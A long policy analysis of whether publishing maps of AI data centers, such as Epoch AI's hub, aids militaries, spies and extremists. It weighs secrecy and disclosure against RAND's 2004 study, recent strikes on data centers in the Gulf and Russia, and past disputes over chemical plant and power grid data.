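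Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) and shell companies are common in US data center projects. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. Wisconsin Watch found NDAs in four of the seven communities with major projects pending in Wisconsin, and other forms of secrecy in the remaining three. In one of the four, Beaver Dam, officials kept a $1 billion Meta project hidden for more than a year.

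The best-known figure comes from Virginia, where sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 data center projects, or about four in five, Bonds told Michigan Public (*Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, 2026). The AI Now Institute gives the same numbers but counts localities, which can have several projects each.

Companies and the officials who sign nondisclosure agreements with them say they need the agreements to protect corporate secrets and negotiate freely. A company that reveals its interest in a site too early may face higher land prices or a rival bidder. The policy newsletter Slow Boring describes an industry team that knows only roughly what its competitors are doing and would like to keep them equally uninformed. Officials may also fear losing the project. Sand Springs, Oklahoma, expects $100 million over 25 years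 from a fee on one development's electricity use, according to The Frontier. The Frontier also found that Oklahoma officials have often promised secrecy to protect the companies involved.

Most of these reasons no longer apply once the company owns the land and has its permits. Security is the only one that would justify keeping a finished data center off a map. Amazon is the clearest example of a company that withholds the exact locations of its data centers. After WikiLeaks published what it said was a list of Amazon's buildings, Data Center Knowledge reported that Amazon named the regions where its data centers stood but never the cities. According to Slow Boring, Amazon still cites security as its reason for not giving exact addresses.

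Secrecy can be little more than a formality, though. An editor at Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, once wrote about a data center on a former airbase in Suffolk, England. The operator's spokesman had mentioned that the base had a Cold War museum and a famous UFO sighting. He then called in some distress to say that the site's name had to stay secret for security reasons, but he was happy for the article to mention the UFO sighting. The editor took out the name, knowing that any reader could find it on Google Maps.

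Lawmakers in several states, including Michigan, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio, have introduced bills to ban NDAs for data centers. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor barred the agencies he oversees from using NDAs on data center projects. Innis (2026) reports in *To NDA Or Not To NDA Your Data Center Proposal?* that some companies are also reconsidering how they use the agreements as communities object.

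### The case for telling governments, and telling the public less

A government can know where every large data center is without making the locations public. The reporting rule in the Biden order worked this way. People who favor confidential reporting argue that a government needs some facts a map can't show, and that companies will answer more frankly if the government keeps their answers confidential.

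Security incidents are the best example of information to report in confidence. Most AI companies have no duty to report them. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, whose IAPS report drew on input from 21 specialists, point out that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. They want AI companies and governments to share information about breaches and near misses. Governments would then understand the threats better and could give companies declassified intelligence in return. The American Security Project says companies rarely report physical intrusions because nothing obliges them to.

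The American Security Project also wants the US government to make AI data centers its 17th critical infrastructure sector. Each sector has a federal agency responsible for it, and the new one would come under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). As Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation has made a similar proposal that also covers AI models and chips. Designation would give companies access to federal help, often free, including threat intelligence and support after an attack. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects frontier models to become critical infrastructure in some form, but he predicts that agencies will fight over which should lead.

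Local police have a more modest request. In Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a writer with decades in policing and national security argues that the officer who answers an emergency call "should not be discovering the facility's importance for the first time." The police need to know in advance who can let them in and which services depend on the building. The writer also wants the company and the emergency services to agree beforehand on how to share information without exposing sensitive customer information. A private briefing can meet these needs better than a public map, which doesn't show whom to call.

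These proposals concern incidents, standards and emergency plans, and none sets out a complete confidential register of AI data centers. But an agency could hardly protect the data centers without a list of them, so the proposals seem to require a register.

The Hawaii Legislature's *SB 1451*, a bill about infrastructure in general, shows how such a register might work. It would make critical infrastructure information confidential when the state's office of homeland security holds it for its security program. The office could share the information with other agencies for security purposes, but they would also have to keep it confidential. The bill would not change people's existing rights to get records from other agencies. A permit in a county's files would stay as open as before, so confidential reporting of this kind gives the government more information without reducing what analysts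 like Epoch's can use.

Governments can also publish a reduced version. The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) advises organizations that most map data is fit for public release, but that a small portion could pose a security risk and might need safeguarding. Under the guidelines, whoever wants to restrict data has to justify it, because release is the default. Similarly, Epoch publishes its data on Chinese GPU clusters only in anonymized form.

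A government can also delay publication. The Florida Senate's *Public Records/Data Centers* (2026) describes a bill that would have let counties and municipalities keep a company's plans for a data center confidential for a limited time. The bill died in March 2026, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 1118* (2026), though a companion bill became law. An amendment proposed in the Florida Senate would have required a state department to publish its contract with a business within 48 hours of the end of the confidentiality period, except for anything still exempt by law. Delay suits commercial secrets, which lose their value once the deal is done, but it does little to stop an attacker, who can wait until the information is published.

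### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four factual questions.

People who favor publishing a map of AI data centers think that anyone capable of a serious attack can already find the sites. Others argue that most of the work is in ranking and measuring the sites, which a map does for the attacker. How much a map helps may differ between an army with its own satellites and a lone saboteur with a laptop.

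If data center builders and frontier labs already know one another's plans well, as mesaoptimizer guessed, a map gives them little competitive advantage. But if many of them know their rivals' plans only roughly, like the team Slow Boring describes, Epoch may be giving them useful intelligence.

**Do regulators need the list to be public?** A government can demand information in confidence, including facts that satellite images don't show, such as who uses the chips. The case for a public list is that outsiders can check it and that it reaches legislators, local officials and foreign governments who would never see a confidential one. It would also be more likely to survive a change of government than a reporting rule that a president can revoke.

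A company that dislikes appearing on Epoch's map could ask for redactions in its permits, build more of its cooling equipment indoors or say less in public. The map would then become less useful to everyone, including regulators who had come to rely on it. Supporters of publication can reply that companies were already using shell companies and NDAs to hide their plans.

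## What a map adds for armed states, spies and saboteurs

How much a map of AI data centers helps an attacker depends on what it shows that the attacker could not learn elsewhere. In 2004, researchers compared the US government's own public maps with other available sources in this way, and their method works for AI data centers with some adjustment.

### A test for added information

The US agencies that restricted access to their maps after September 11 did so under time pressure and with little guidance. According to RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, with the US Geological Survey as its partner, sponsored a study of whether such information helps attackers. Baker, Lachman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, published the full results as *Mapping the Risks*. They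 suggest that officials ask three questions about any public source, in this order:

- Is it useful? Information can help an attacker choose and find a target, or plan the attack itself.
- Is it unique? The attacker may be able to get the same thing from another map, a company's website or a visit to the place.
- What would the public lose? Officials should weigh any gain in security against the harm to people who rely on the information.

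The last question applies only to information that is both useful to an attacker and hard to get elsewhere. The researchers argue that restricting anything else creates a false sense of security and draws attention and money away from better protection.

RAND also separated choosing a target from planning an attack. Many public sources show which sites exist and roughly where they are. Planning an attack takes detailed, current knowledge of a site's interior and security, and little of that is public. RAND therefore advised officials to look most closely at information that would help with planning. It made an exception for location data that reveals a critical point in a network that is not obvious or widely known. A huge AI campus that few people have heard of might come close to that exception.

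### What RAND counted

The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs, offices and initiatives, at 30 agencies and departments, that published geographic information. From these they picked the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information about important sites, which biased the sample toward finding such information.

At first, RAND's map specialists worked by themselves and thought that 493 of the datasets might be relevant to an attacker. They then reviewed the datasets with colleagues who had studied what attackers need by working through hypothetical attacks on many kinds of site. Most of the apparent risk disappeared after this review.

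| Result | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant to map specialists | 493 | 78.4% |
| Possibly useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Possibly useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Critical, meaning an attack could not go ahead without it | 0 | 0% |

Agencies had withdrawn the last four datasets or put them behind passwords by the time the study came out. Of the 36 datasets that might have been useful to an attacker, about 85% could help to locate a target, about a quarter to select one and about a fifth to plan an attack. Some could help with more than one of these.

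To judge whether the information on federal websites was unique, RAND searched over 2,000 websites outside the federal government and found more than 300 alternative sources. One case study was an oil platform off California that appeared on a federal website. Nautical charts also showed the platform, because ships have to avoid it. A diving magazine described the water around it, a geologists' tour had posted detailed photographs, and a television series had set an entire episode there. RAND rated the federal page as unimportant to an attacker.

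These results rest on specialists' judgment because the team had no records of real attackers using the datasets. RAND therefore did not conclude whether federal maps gave attackers a special benefit. Its sample suggested only that risky information, if it existed, was scarce.

The study left out new information that someone might create by combining sources, both for lack of time and because of how the sponsors had defined the task. Epoch AI's hub is a product of that kind, so the study's low counts can't simply be carried over to it. The researchers noted that users could search some federal databases by attributes such as industry or zip code, and thought this might help an attacker choose targets. They considered it a limited advantage that deserved more study.

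Since 2004, commercial satellite images have become easier to buy, and companies now routinely announce large data centers, so an attacker has more alternatives than the study assumed.

### The test applied to each detail

Epoch AI publishes every kind of detail in the table below except security arrangements. The ratings are judgments made by applying RAND's questions to AI data centers.

| Detail | Use to an attacker | Available elsewhere? | What the public would lose |
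|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Finding a site already chosen | Usually, in permits and news reports | The means to check an entry |
| Capacity | Choosing among sites | Often, but scattered and in different units | Most of the map's value for policy |
| Owner and tenant | Choosing by company or customer | Owners usually, tenants often not | Knowledge of who controls AI compute |
| Construction date | Telling a running site from an unfinished one | Partly, from free satellite images | Checks on company schedules |
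| Security arrangements | Planning an attack | Rarely | Very little |

An address is useful only to someone who has already chosen a site, and that person can usually find it in other ways. Amazon's sites are a partial exception because the company does not give out exact addresses. Publishing only the county would hinder an attacker more than a legislator, who rarely needs a street address, but it would hide little unless Epoch AI also removed site names and satellite pictures. Anyone can look up most large campuses by name, and the pictures show what to look for. Without the names and pictures, outsiders could no longer check Epoch's work.

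Rounding the capacity figures would be even less effective, because it protects a site only if attackers need more precision than other readers do. "About 500 megawatts" is precise enough for both a regulator and someone looking for a large target. Epoch's figures are already uncertain by a factor of about 1.4.

A map could add the most by naming a data center's tenants, because owners seldom publish lists of their customers. Epoch's evidence is weakest on tenants, and a wrong guess could make one company a target because of another's business. Epoch could leave out its speculative names with little loss to the public, since regulators shouldn't act on guesses either. There is much less reason to leave out tenants that companies have announced themselves.

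An attacker can use construction dates to tell whether a site is running yet, but free images already show this roughly, and companies tend to publicize openings. The dates are more useful to people who want to check a developer's promises, as the Federation of American Scientists did with Khazna's schedule.

Security arrangements are the one clear case for secrecy. RAND rated current knowledge of security measures among the information an attacker would value most, and it is hard to get from public sources. Publishing it would do the public little good because a regulator can ask for it in confidence. Even a simple label showing which sites meet a security standard would reveal which ones don't.

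Epoch's annotated satellite pictures need more thought than the table suggests. They show how a campus is laid out, which is closer to the information needed to plan an attack than a dot on a map is. Anyone can buy similar images, but the labels are Epoch's own work. Removing the labels would make it harder for other analysts to find mistakes like the one Epoch made at Microsoft's Fairwater site. Epoch could publish its estimates from the pictures and give the labeled versions to researchers on request.

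### States at war: the Gulf

Early on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Banks, payment services and delivery apps in the region lost service. The strikes are believed to be the first deliberate air attacks on data centers in a conflict, according to Kahn (2026), *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

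Iran's reasons for choosing these sites are only partly clear. Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defense research institute, think it highly likely that the strikes in the Emirates were deliberate, because Iran had been hitting other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely. It is less certain that Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. Iran's Fars news agency claimed that it did, Kahn reports, and Amazon declined to comment on the claim.

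Jarnecki and Sylvia suggest three motives, which may have overlapped. Iran may have wanted to scare investors away from Gulf states that host American technology companies, to disrupt military computing or learn something about it, or to make ordinary people feel the war by interrupting everyday services. They consider it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used these particular buildings. This fits the Revolutionary Guard's statement to state media that the attacks were meant to identify the sites' role in supporting the enemy.

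A map like Epoch's would not have answered that question. It estimates AI compute and, at best, names the main company using the chips, but a commercial cloud site may serve thousands of customers. Cloud companies can also move customers' work between sites. RUSI points out that this makes it hard for a military to tell whether a site counts as a lawful target. A public list of tenants could in principle protect civilian sites as well as expose military ones, but it would soon be out of date.

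About ten days after the strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list headed "Iran's New Targets," according to Adnkronos' *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran’s crosshairs* (2026). The list had about 30 locations linked to companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Tasnim chose most of them because they developed AI or coordinated cloud services in the region, and four offices because of alleged links to military organizations. The report gives no source for the locations.

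Many of the targets on Tasnim's list were offices, which an AI data center map leaves out. The list grouped targets by company and alleged role and gave no measure of computing capacity, so a ranking of sites by H100-equivalents would have been little help in compiling it.

Later threats also targeted companies. On March 31, the Revolutionary Guard named 18 American technology and AI companies that it accused of supplying targeting data for assassinations, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*. The list included Boeing, Tesla and JP Morgan, none of which is mainly a data center company. The Guard then claimed strikes on an Amazon site in Bahrain and an Oracle site in Dubai. IntelliNews could not verify the claims, and Dubai's media office denied the Oracle claim.

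The Guard then released a video on April 3 threatening Stargate UAE by name. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the AI campus, which is under construction in Abu Dhabi. According to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), the video cut from a blurred satellite view to sharp night-vision footage, with the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google."

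This video is the best available evidence on whether blurring a site on a map protects it, and it suggests that blurring doesn't do much. But the video is propaganda, so it doesn't show how Iran obtained the footage or how well Iran knew the site. Iran didn't need a map to learn that the campus mattered, because OpenAI and its partners had promoted it as the flagship of their overseas plans and the Emirati AI minister had put its cost above $30 billion. Iran made the threat before the campus was running, so an opening date on a map would have made no difference. As of April 6, Iran had not carried out the threat.

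None of these accounts mentions a public map of data centers. Epoch's hub probably played no part, since it had launched with only American sites and concentrates on AI campuses, whereas the Amazon sites ran ordinary cloud services. But armies rarely explain how they locate targets. Just as little is known about how the other side chose its targets. Georgia Tech cites a report that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data center belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on March 11, but doesn't explain how the site was chosen.

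### States at war: Russia and Ukraine

On October 8, 2026, drones hit a data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, owned by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026) reports that a fire forced Yandex to stop operations there. A second Yandex site, in the Kaluga region, lost several modules on October 9, and the company shut down a third, in Vladimir, on October 11 after another attack. Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) reports that the three strikes came within four days.

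Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centers for weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* reports that Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies since September 23. Neither this article nor the other reports explain how Russia chose which data centers to attack.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, gave the clearest statement of a motive. After the Sasovo strike, he said Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion" to attacks on its data centers, according to the Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. He didn't explicitly claim responsibility for the strikes. If retaliation was the motive, Ukraine first decided to hit data centers and then looked for Russian ones, and Yandex was an obvious choice.

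Even the target at Sasovo is uncertain. The data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool factory that supplies Russia's defense industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* could not establish whether the attack was aimed at the factory, the data center or both. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir make it more likely that Yandex was a target, but they don't settle what the drones were meant to hit on the first night.

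Almost everything a map would have shown about Sasovo was already public, mostly because of Yandex and Russian officials. Yandex called it its largest data center, and in 2022 the regional governor described it as a high-tech complex with tens of thousands of servers. Yandex also said in 2021 that the site held two of the three supercomputers it uses to train its AI models, according to NDTV's *Drone Strike Hits Major Data Centre Owned By Leading Russian AI Company*. The more powerful of the two ranked 19th that year on the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

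The Top500 is a public ranking by computing capacity, much like the one that worries critics of Epoch's map, which raises the question of whether Ukraine chose its targets by compute. Yandex's third supercomputer is in Vladimir, so the strikes hit both sites that house Yandex's supercomputers. That fits a campaign against Russian AI, but it is weak evidence for one. If Ukraine had picked three of Yandex's five large data centers at random, it would have hit both supercomputer sites 30% of the time, assuming Vladimir is among the five.

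Confusion over which site is largest counts slightly against a ranking. IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia* reports that Firepoint, the Ukrainian company that made the drones, described the Kaluga site as Yandex's largest. Yandex says its largest is Sasovo. They may have been measuring different things, or Firepoint may have been boasting. Both sites were hit within two days.

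Nothing in the reports connects Epoch's hub to these strikes. Epoch leaves out most older sites, and Yandex set up at Sasovo in 2014. Two open-source groups used public information to identify the burning site, but only after it was hit.

Russia has treated online maps as a danger during the war. The Romanian news site Ziare reported in *Rusia obligă Google să șteargă hărți și imagini* that in January 2025 a Moscow court ordered Yandex to remove pictures of an oil refinery from its map service. Drones had already attacked the refinery four times in 2024, so we can't tell from the order whether removing the pictures earlier would have helped.

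### Intelligence services

An intelligence service usually wants the model weights or customers' data inside a data center, or an estimate of how fast a rival is progressing. A public map helps mostly with the estimate. A service with its own satellites and informants can make a better one, and may already know who the tenants are. It could use Epoch's figures as a free check on its own.

Intelligence services with small budgets gain more. They could buy commercial images, but they would still have to find the sites and work out what the images show, which Epoch has already done. A small state that wants to know how much compute an American company has could save months by starting from Epoch's hub.

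That does give away information, but stealing from a data center takes much more than knowing its size. The map doesn't show where a company keeps its model weights, and a campus that trains a model today may serve customers next month. Spies can also break in over a network, and a street address is of little use for that. In 2024, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a Russian data center with military ties, according to Georgia Tech.

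None of the documented cases shows a spy using a public map of data centers, but this is weak evidence because espionage cases often stay secret. A better reason to expect such a map to help spies only a little is that it leaves out what they would most need, information about people, networks and security.

### Domestic extremists

A free map should help a lone attacker more than it helps any army, because he has no satellites, no analysts and little money. The best-documented American case, which predates the AI maps, is that of Seth Pendley, a Texan who planned to bomb an Amazon data center in Virginia. The FBI arrested him in April 2021 after he tried to buy what he thought were explosives from an undercover employee. He pleaded guilty and received a ten-year prison sentence.

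According to the US Justice Department, Pendley targeted Amazon because he believed its servers supported the FBI, the CIA and other agencies, and he hoped to knock out about 70% of the internet. Epoch's hub appeared four years later, so it can't have guided him. It isn't publicly clear how he first found the building, but general directories of data centers were already online, and the Virginia suburbs where he planned to strike were well known for their data centers.

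His case shows that a person without special resources could choose a data center as a target using the information available in 2021. He also badly misjudged the target, since one campus does not carry most of the internet. A ranking by AI compute would not have corrected this mistake, because it doesn't measure how much of the internet a site carries.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on a leaked bulletin that, if genuine, shows American police have begun to write about the danger. Such bulletins show what worries officials, but they are poor evidence of how attackers choose targets, especially if they treat lawful opposition to a project as a warning sign, as critics feared this one did.

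More people are angry about AI itself than in 2021. Someone who wanted to attack AI, rather than the government or the internet, would have a reason to look for the sites with the most AI compute, and Epoch's map sorts sites that way. None of the cases here involves such a person, but the map would be more useful to one than it was to Iran, Ukraine or Pendley.

### Whether the ranking is what the map adds

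Critics of publication can accept that the addresses were already public and still object that the map ranks the sites by importance. This argument from compilation is weakest for the top-ranked sites, such as Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, which are well known from the news and whose owners advertise their size. It is strongest for large sites that have attracted little attention, such as the Amazon and Microsoft campuses that Epoch's staff found by chance in Ohio. A reader of the hub can learn that such a site exists and how it compares with the famous ones. But a saboteur who wanted attention would have less reason to choose an obscure campus.

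In the cases above, attackers seem to have cared more about who owned a site than how much compute it had. Iran threatened American companies, Ukraine struck the company known as Russia's Google, and Pendley wanted to hurt the federal government through Amazon. Compute may have influenced the choice of Yandex sites, and Stargate UAE's planned size surely contributed to its fame. But these are few cases, and two of the three attackers chose general cloud services over specialized AI campuses. A government that wanted to set back a rival's AI program might care far more about how sites rank by compute, though it would also be the kind of attacker most able to produce its own ranking.

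On RAND's scale, a source that might be useful and has some substitutes rates low for significance, meaning it probably does not warrant restriction but deserves a closer look. That seems about right for most individual entries on Epoch's map. The full ranking is harder to replace. SemiAnalysis sells a comparable product, but a lone extremist is unlikely to pay for it, so the ranking could rate medium for that reader. RAND advised officials to examine such sources more closely, in case limiting access to the sensitive parts would improve security.

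Limiting access is difficult when the sensitive information is how sites compare in capacity. Removing the ranked view wouldn't help, since anyone can download the table and sort it. Epoch would have to replace each site's capacity with totals, for example by company or state. RAND mentions this kind of aggregation as a way to protect sensitive information while keeping data useful, and the US census uses it to protect privacy.

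Publishing only company totals would still show who has the most compute, but outsiders could no longer check those totals site by site or work out how long a training run would take at a particular campus. They would also lose the comparison that shows whether a company's announcement is exaggerated. RAND found that nobody had developed a good way to measure what the public gains from open maps, so officials would have to judge these losses roughly. If they removed the sites from an AI map, they would give up known uses to guard against an attacker who has not yet appeared.

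## What happened with maps of chemical plants, power grids and cables

Governments have also had to decide whether to publish the locations of chemical plants, power grids and cable routes. The US government has gone back and forth over the same chemical plants for almost thirty years.

### Worst-case scenarios for chemical plants

In 1984 a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress later required American plants that hold large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals to send a risk management plan to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and about 15,000 plants had done so by 2000. In each plan, the company estimated how far a worst-case release would spread and how many people lived within that distance. Congress wanted the public to have the plans, so the EPA designed a database that it could put on the internet.

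The FBI learned of this in December 1997, according to a former official's testimony, and raised concerns. The CIA and an association of fire chiefs also raised concerns. In late 1998 the EPA dropped its plan to post the casualty estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Drops Plan to Put Disaster Data on the Web*. The EPA and the FBI acknowledged that terrorists might attack the plants even without the data.

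Anyone could still request the database under the Freedom of Information Act and post it themselves. The House Committee on Commerce discussed the problem at a February hearing, *Internet Posting of Chemical “Worst Case” Scenarios: A Roadmap for Terrorists* (1999). Later that year, Congress exempted the worst-case scenarios from the act and ordered two studies to be done before the government wrote permanent rules. The Justice Department studied how much posting the data would increase the risk of crime, and the EPA studied how much publicity would reduce accidents.

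The Justice Department concluded in its *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) that the data would give terrorists "one-stop shopping" for targets. Nobody had yet deliberately caused a chemical release at an American industrial plant, but police had foiled two plots in the previous two years, according to the EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), the proposed rule that followed the studies.

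The department's reasoning is the closest official precedent for the argument from compilation. The department rated the estimates of consequences as the most dangerous part of the plans, because a reader could use them to compare plants and choose among them. It was least worried about the sections on safety equipment, partly because other public parts of the plans contained almost the same information. It accepted that someone with technical skill could assemble some of the data from public sources, but posting the finished estimates would make that skill unnecessary.

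Congress had already made a similar judgment in the 1999 law, which lets officials describe the substance of a plant's worst-case scenario to the public but bars them from disclosing any statewide or national ranking of plants based on these scenarios. An official who willfully violates the law can be fined up to $1 million for a single year.

The EPA reached a different conclusion about the same data. Companies had reported about 1,900 serious accidents between mid-1994 and mid-1999, which killed 33 people and injured 8,300. The agency expected publicity to push companies to reduce the risk of accidents, as it seemed to have pushed them to cut toxic emissions. The government publishes each factory's emissions, and the reported total had fallen by 43% since 1988 while industrial production rose by 28%. The EPA admitted that other factors had contributed to the fall.

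It also found that people rarely ask for information they have to request on paper. About 3,200 local committees held records on hazardous chemicals at some 560,000 facilities, and together they received around 3,500 requests a year, or about one each. Scorecard, an environmental group's website that ranked polluters by county, state and nation, drew more than half a million page views a month. A site that offered the same emissions data without the rankings got 240,000 searches a year. Page views and searches are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large. The rankings seem to have attracted much of the public interest, and they were also what the Justice Department feared most.

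The two agencies proposed a compromise. The government would set up at least 50 reading rooms around the country, where anyone who showed identification could look at the worst-case scenarios for up to ten plants a month. Visitors could take notes but not make copies. These rules would make collecting the whole dataset slow and prevent anyone from doing it anonymously. The government would put less sensitive details online.

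The restrictions made many local officials unwilling to obtain or discuss the scenarios, which Congress probably didn't intend. The officials feared prosecution, even though the law punishes only willful disclosure.

### The chemical map that came and went

The EPA still keeps the worst-case scenarios off the internet. Since 2017 the dispute has been about the rest of each plan, such as the chemicals a plant holds and the accidents it has had. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) covers most of this history.

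| Year | What changed | Argument for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Companies had to give hazard information to anyone who asked, within 45 days | Neighbors and emergency crews need it to prepare |
| 2019 | The EPA removed this duty | The 2017 rule gave too little weight to the danger of gathering scattered facts in one place |
| 2024 | Companies had to answer people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles, and the EPA put a searchable map online | Studies found no link between such information and deliberate attacks |
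| 2025 | The EPA took the map down | Industry groups had complained of security risks |
| 2026 | The EPA proposed to end the companies' duty and provide an online tool without a map, searchable only by county or plant name | A balance between access and security, and lower costs for companies |

The online tool went live on March 1, 2024, according to the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025). It covered nearly 12,000 plants and, as the 1999 law requires, left out the worst-case scenarios and any ranking based on them. The American Chemistry Council and other industry groups asked the EPA to remove it, according to EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*. Jacobin's *Trump’s EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025) reports that the agency shut it down late on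 a Friday in April 2025.

The same coalition added the plants to its own website, which also shows how close they are to schools and hospitals, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Chemical Incident Tracker*. Since anyone could soon find the locations again, the removal probably inconvenienced the EPA's ordinary users more than it hindered an attacker.

In its 2026 proposal, the EPA wrote that it knew of no new data linking the publication of this information to more crime or deliberate chemical releases. It cited a database of attacks on the process industries in which researchers had found no terrorist event in North America since the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. It also noted that the government had published toxic emissions by plant without adding to security risks. It still proposed to drop the map. It also asked for comments on the stricter option of taking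 the tool offline permanently, although it had earlier warned that withholding the data might breach its duty to post frequently requested records.

Chernila and Pacenza (2026), writing for a network of researchers that tracks environmental data, object in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities* that the EPA still relies on the Justice Department's 2000 report. They also doubt the cost argument. The EPA put the cost of companies' information duties at $12.8 million a year, or about $1,100 per plant.

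Their best example of harm is an explosion at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 2026. The plant's plan was no longer online, so neighbors couldn't look it up. But this doesn't show that anyone would have been safer with the plan. Emergency officials have a legal right to the worst-case scenarios, so the removal probably hurt residents more than fire crews.

Reported accidents fell from 147 at 12,396 plants in 2014 to 81 at 11,510 plants in 2023, before the EPA's map went online. Plants evidently became safer without the map, but we can't tell from these figures whether they would have improved faster with it.

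Without a public map, residents have to ask local committees, some of which may not be working. In a 2023 survey, states reported 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or whose status was unknown, so roughly a third might have nobody to answer a resident's questions.

### The list of critical substations

Early in 2013, the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the reliability of the US high-voltage grid, asked his staff to identify the most important substations and simulate their failure. He then shared results with power companies and federal officials to get them to improve security. Staff members feared the list would help terrorists and had people who saw it sign nondisclosure agreements. For nearly a year, nobody obtained a formal review of whether the material should be classified, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's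 *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015).

In April 2013, unidentified attackers damaged a substation near San Jose, California, but officials avoided a blackout. In March 2014, The Wall Street Journal reported the study's finding that losing a handful of substations could black out the country for months, according to WGBH's *Small-Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid, Report Says* (2014). The newspaper did not name the substations, but Cheryl LaFleur, by then the commission's acting head, said the article "crosses the line from transparency to irresponsibility," according to Courthouse News.

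The former chairman who had ordered the study told investigators that he considered it unclassified because his staff had drawn it from public sources. But in April 2014 the inspector general warned the commission in a *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information* that the material might be classified.

The Energy Department's reviewers decided in August that it was not. They thought the simulations relied on very unlikely assumptions, and that parts of the grid would have kept power even under those assumptions. Commission staff had described the scenarios as hypothetical when they asked for the review, and the inspector general concluded that the staff had discredited their own results.

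We can therefore learn little from this case about the danger of publishing a correct ranking. The press published an alarming claim from a study that few outsiders could check, and the government later disowned it. Errors in Epoch AI's estimates are less likely to last as long, because Epoch shows its working and people have written in with corrections.

Another reason officials did not classify the study was that power companies had to fix the weaknesses, and most people at those companies had no security clearance. The inspector general replied that the government could have arranged clearances. He also found that nobody could punish a former official or an outsider for disclosing material that was sensitive but unclassified. A confidential register of AI data centers would have the same problem unless a law provided penalties for disclosure.

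None of these accounts connects an attack to the leak. The attention may have benefited the public, since that spring regulators ordered grid operators to draft physical security standards, according to Physics Today's *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (2014). But the San Jose attack alone might have prompted the order.

Extremists did use public grid maps years later. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Brandon Russell and Sarah Beth Clendaniel plotted to attack the Baltimore region's power supply. Russell posted links to open-source maps that showed substations, according to *Florida Man Sentenced to 20 Years*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland. The FBI stopped the plot, and Clendaniel received 18 years in prison. In the announcement, prosecutors didn't tie the pair to the 2014 leak or explain how much the maps helped.

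This is stronger evidence than the case of Seth Pendley, because nobody has said publicly how he first found the Amazon building he meant to attack. This evidence shows that people planning violence pass around free maps of infrastructure. A list of AI data centers sorted by size could circulate the same way.

### Germany after the Berlin blackouts

In September 2025, an attack on Berlin's grid cut off about 50,000 customers for up to 35 hours. A second attack on January 3, 2026 left nearly 50,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses without power, some of them until the fifth day. These figures come from members of parliament, whose questions are printed in the German government's reply, *Stärkung der kritischen Energieinfrastruktur* (Bundesregierung, 2026). A group calling itself Vulkangruppe ("volcano group") claimed the January attack in a letter that the authorities judged authentic,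 according to the Bundestag's *Anschlag auf die Stromversorgung in Berlin*.

Politicians soon began discussing the rules that require energy companies to publish data about their networks. dpa-AFX's *Transparenzregeln für kritische Infrastruktur ändern* reports that Christoph de Vries, a junior minister in the interior ministry, called such rules a kind of invitation to the enemies of democracy. The association of municipal utilities suggested that operators publish the location and capacity of sensitive sites in a form simplified enough to be harmless.

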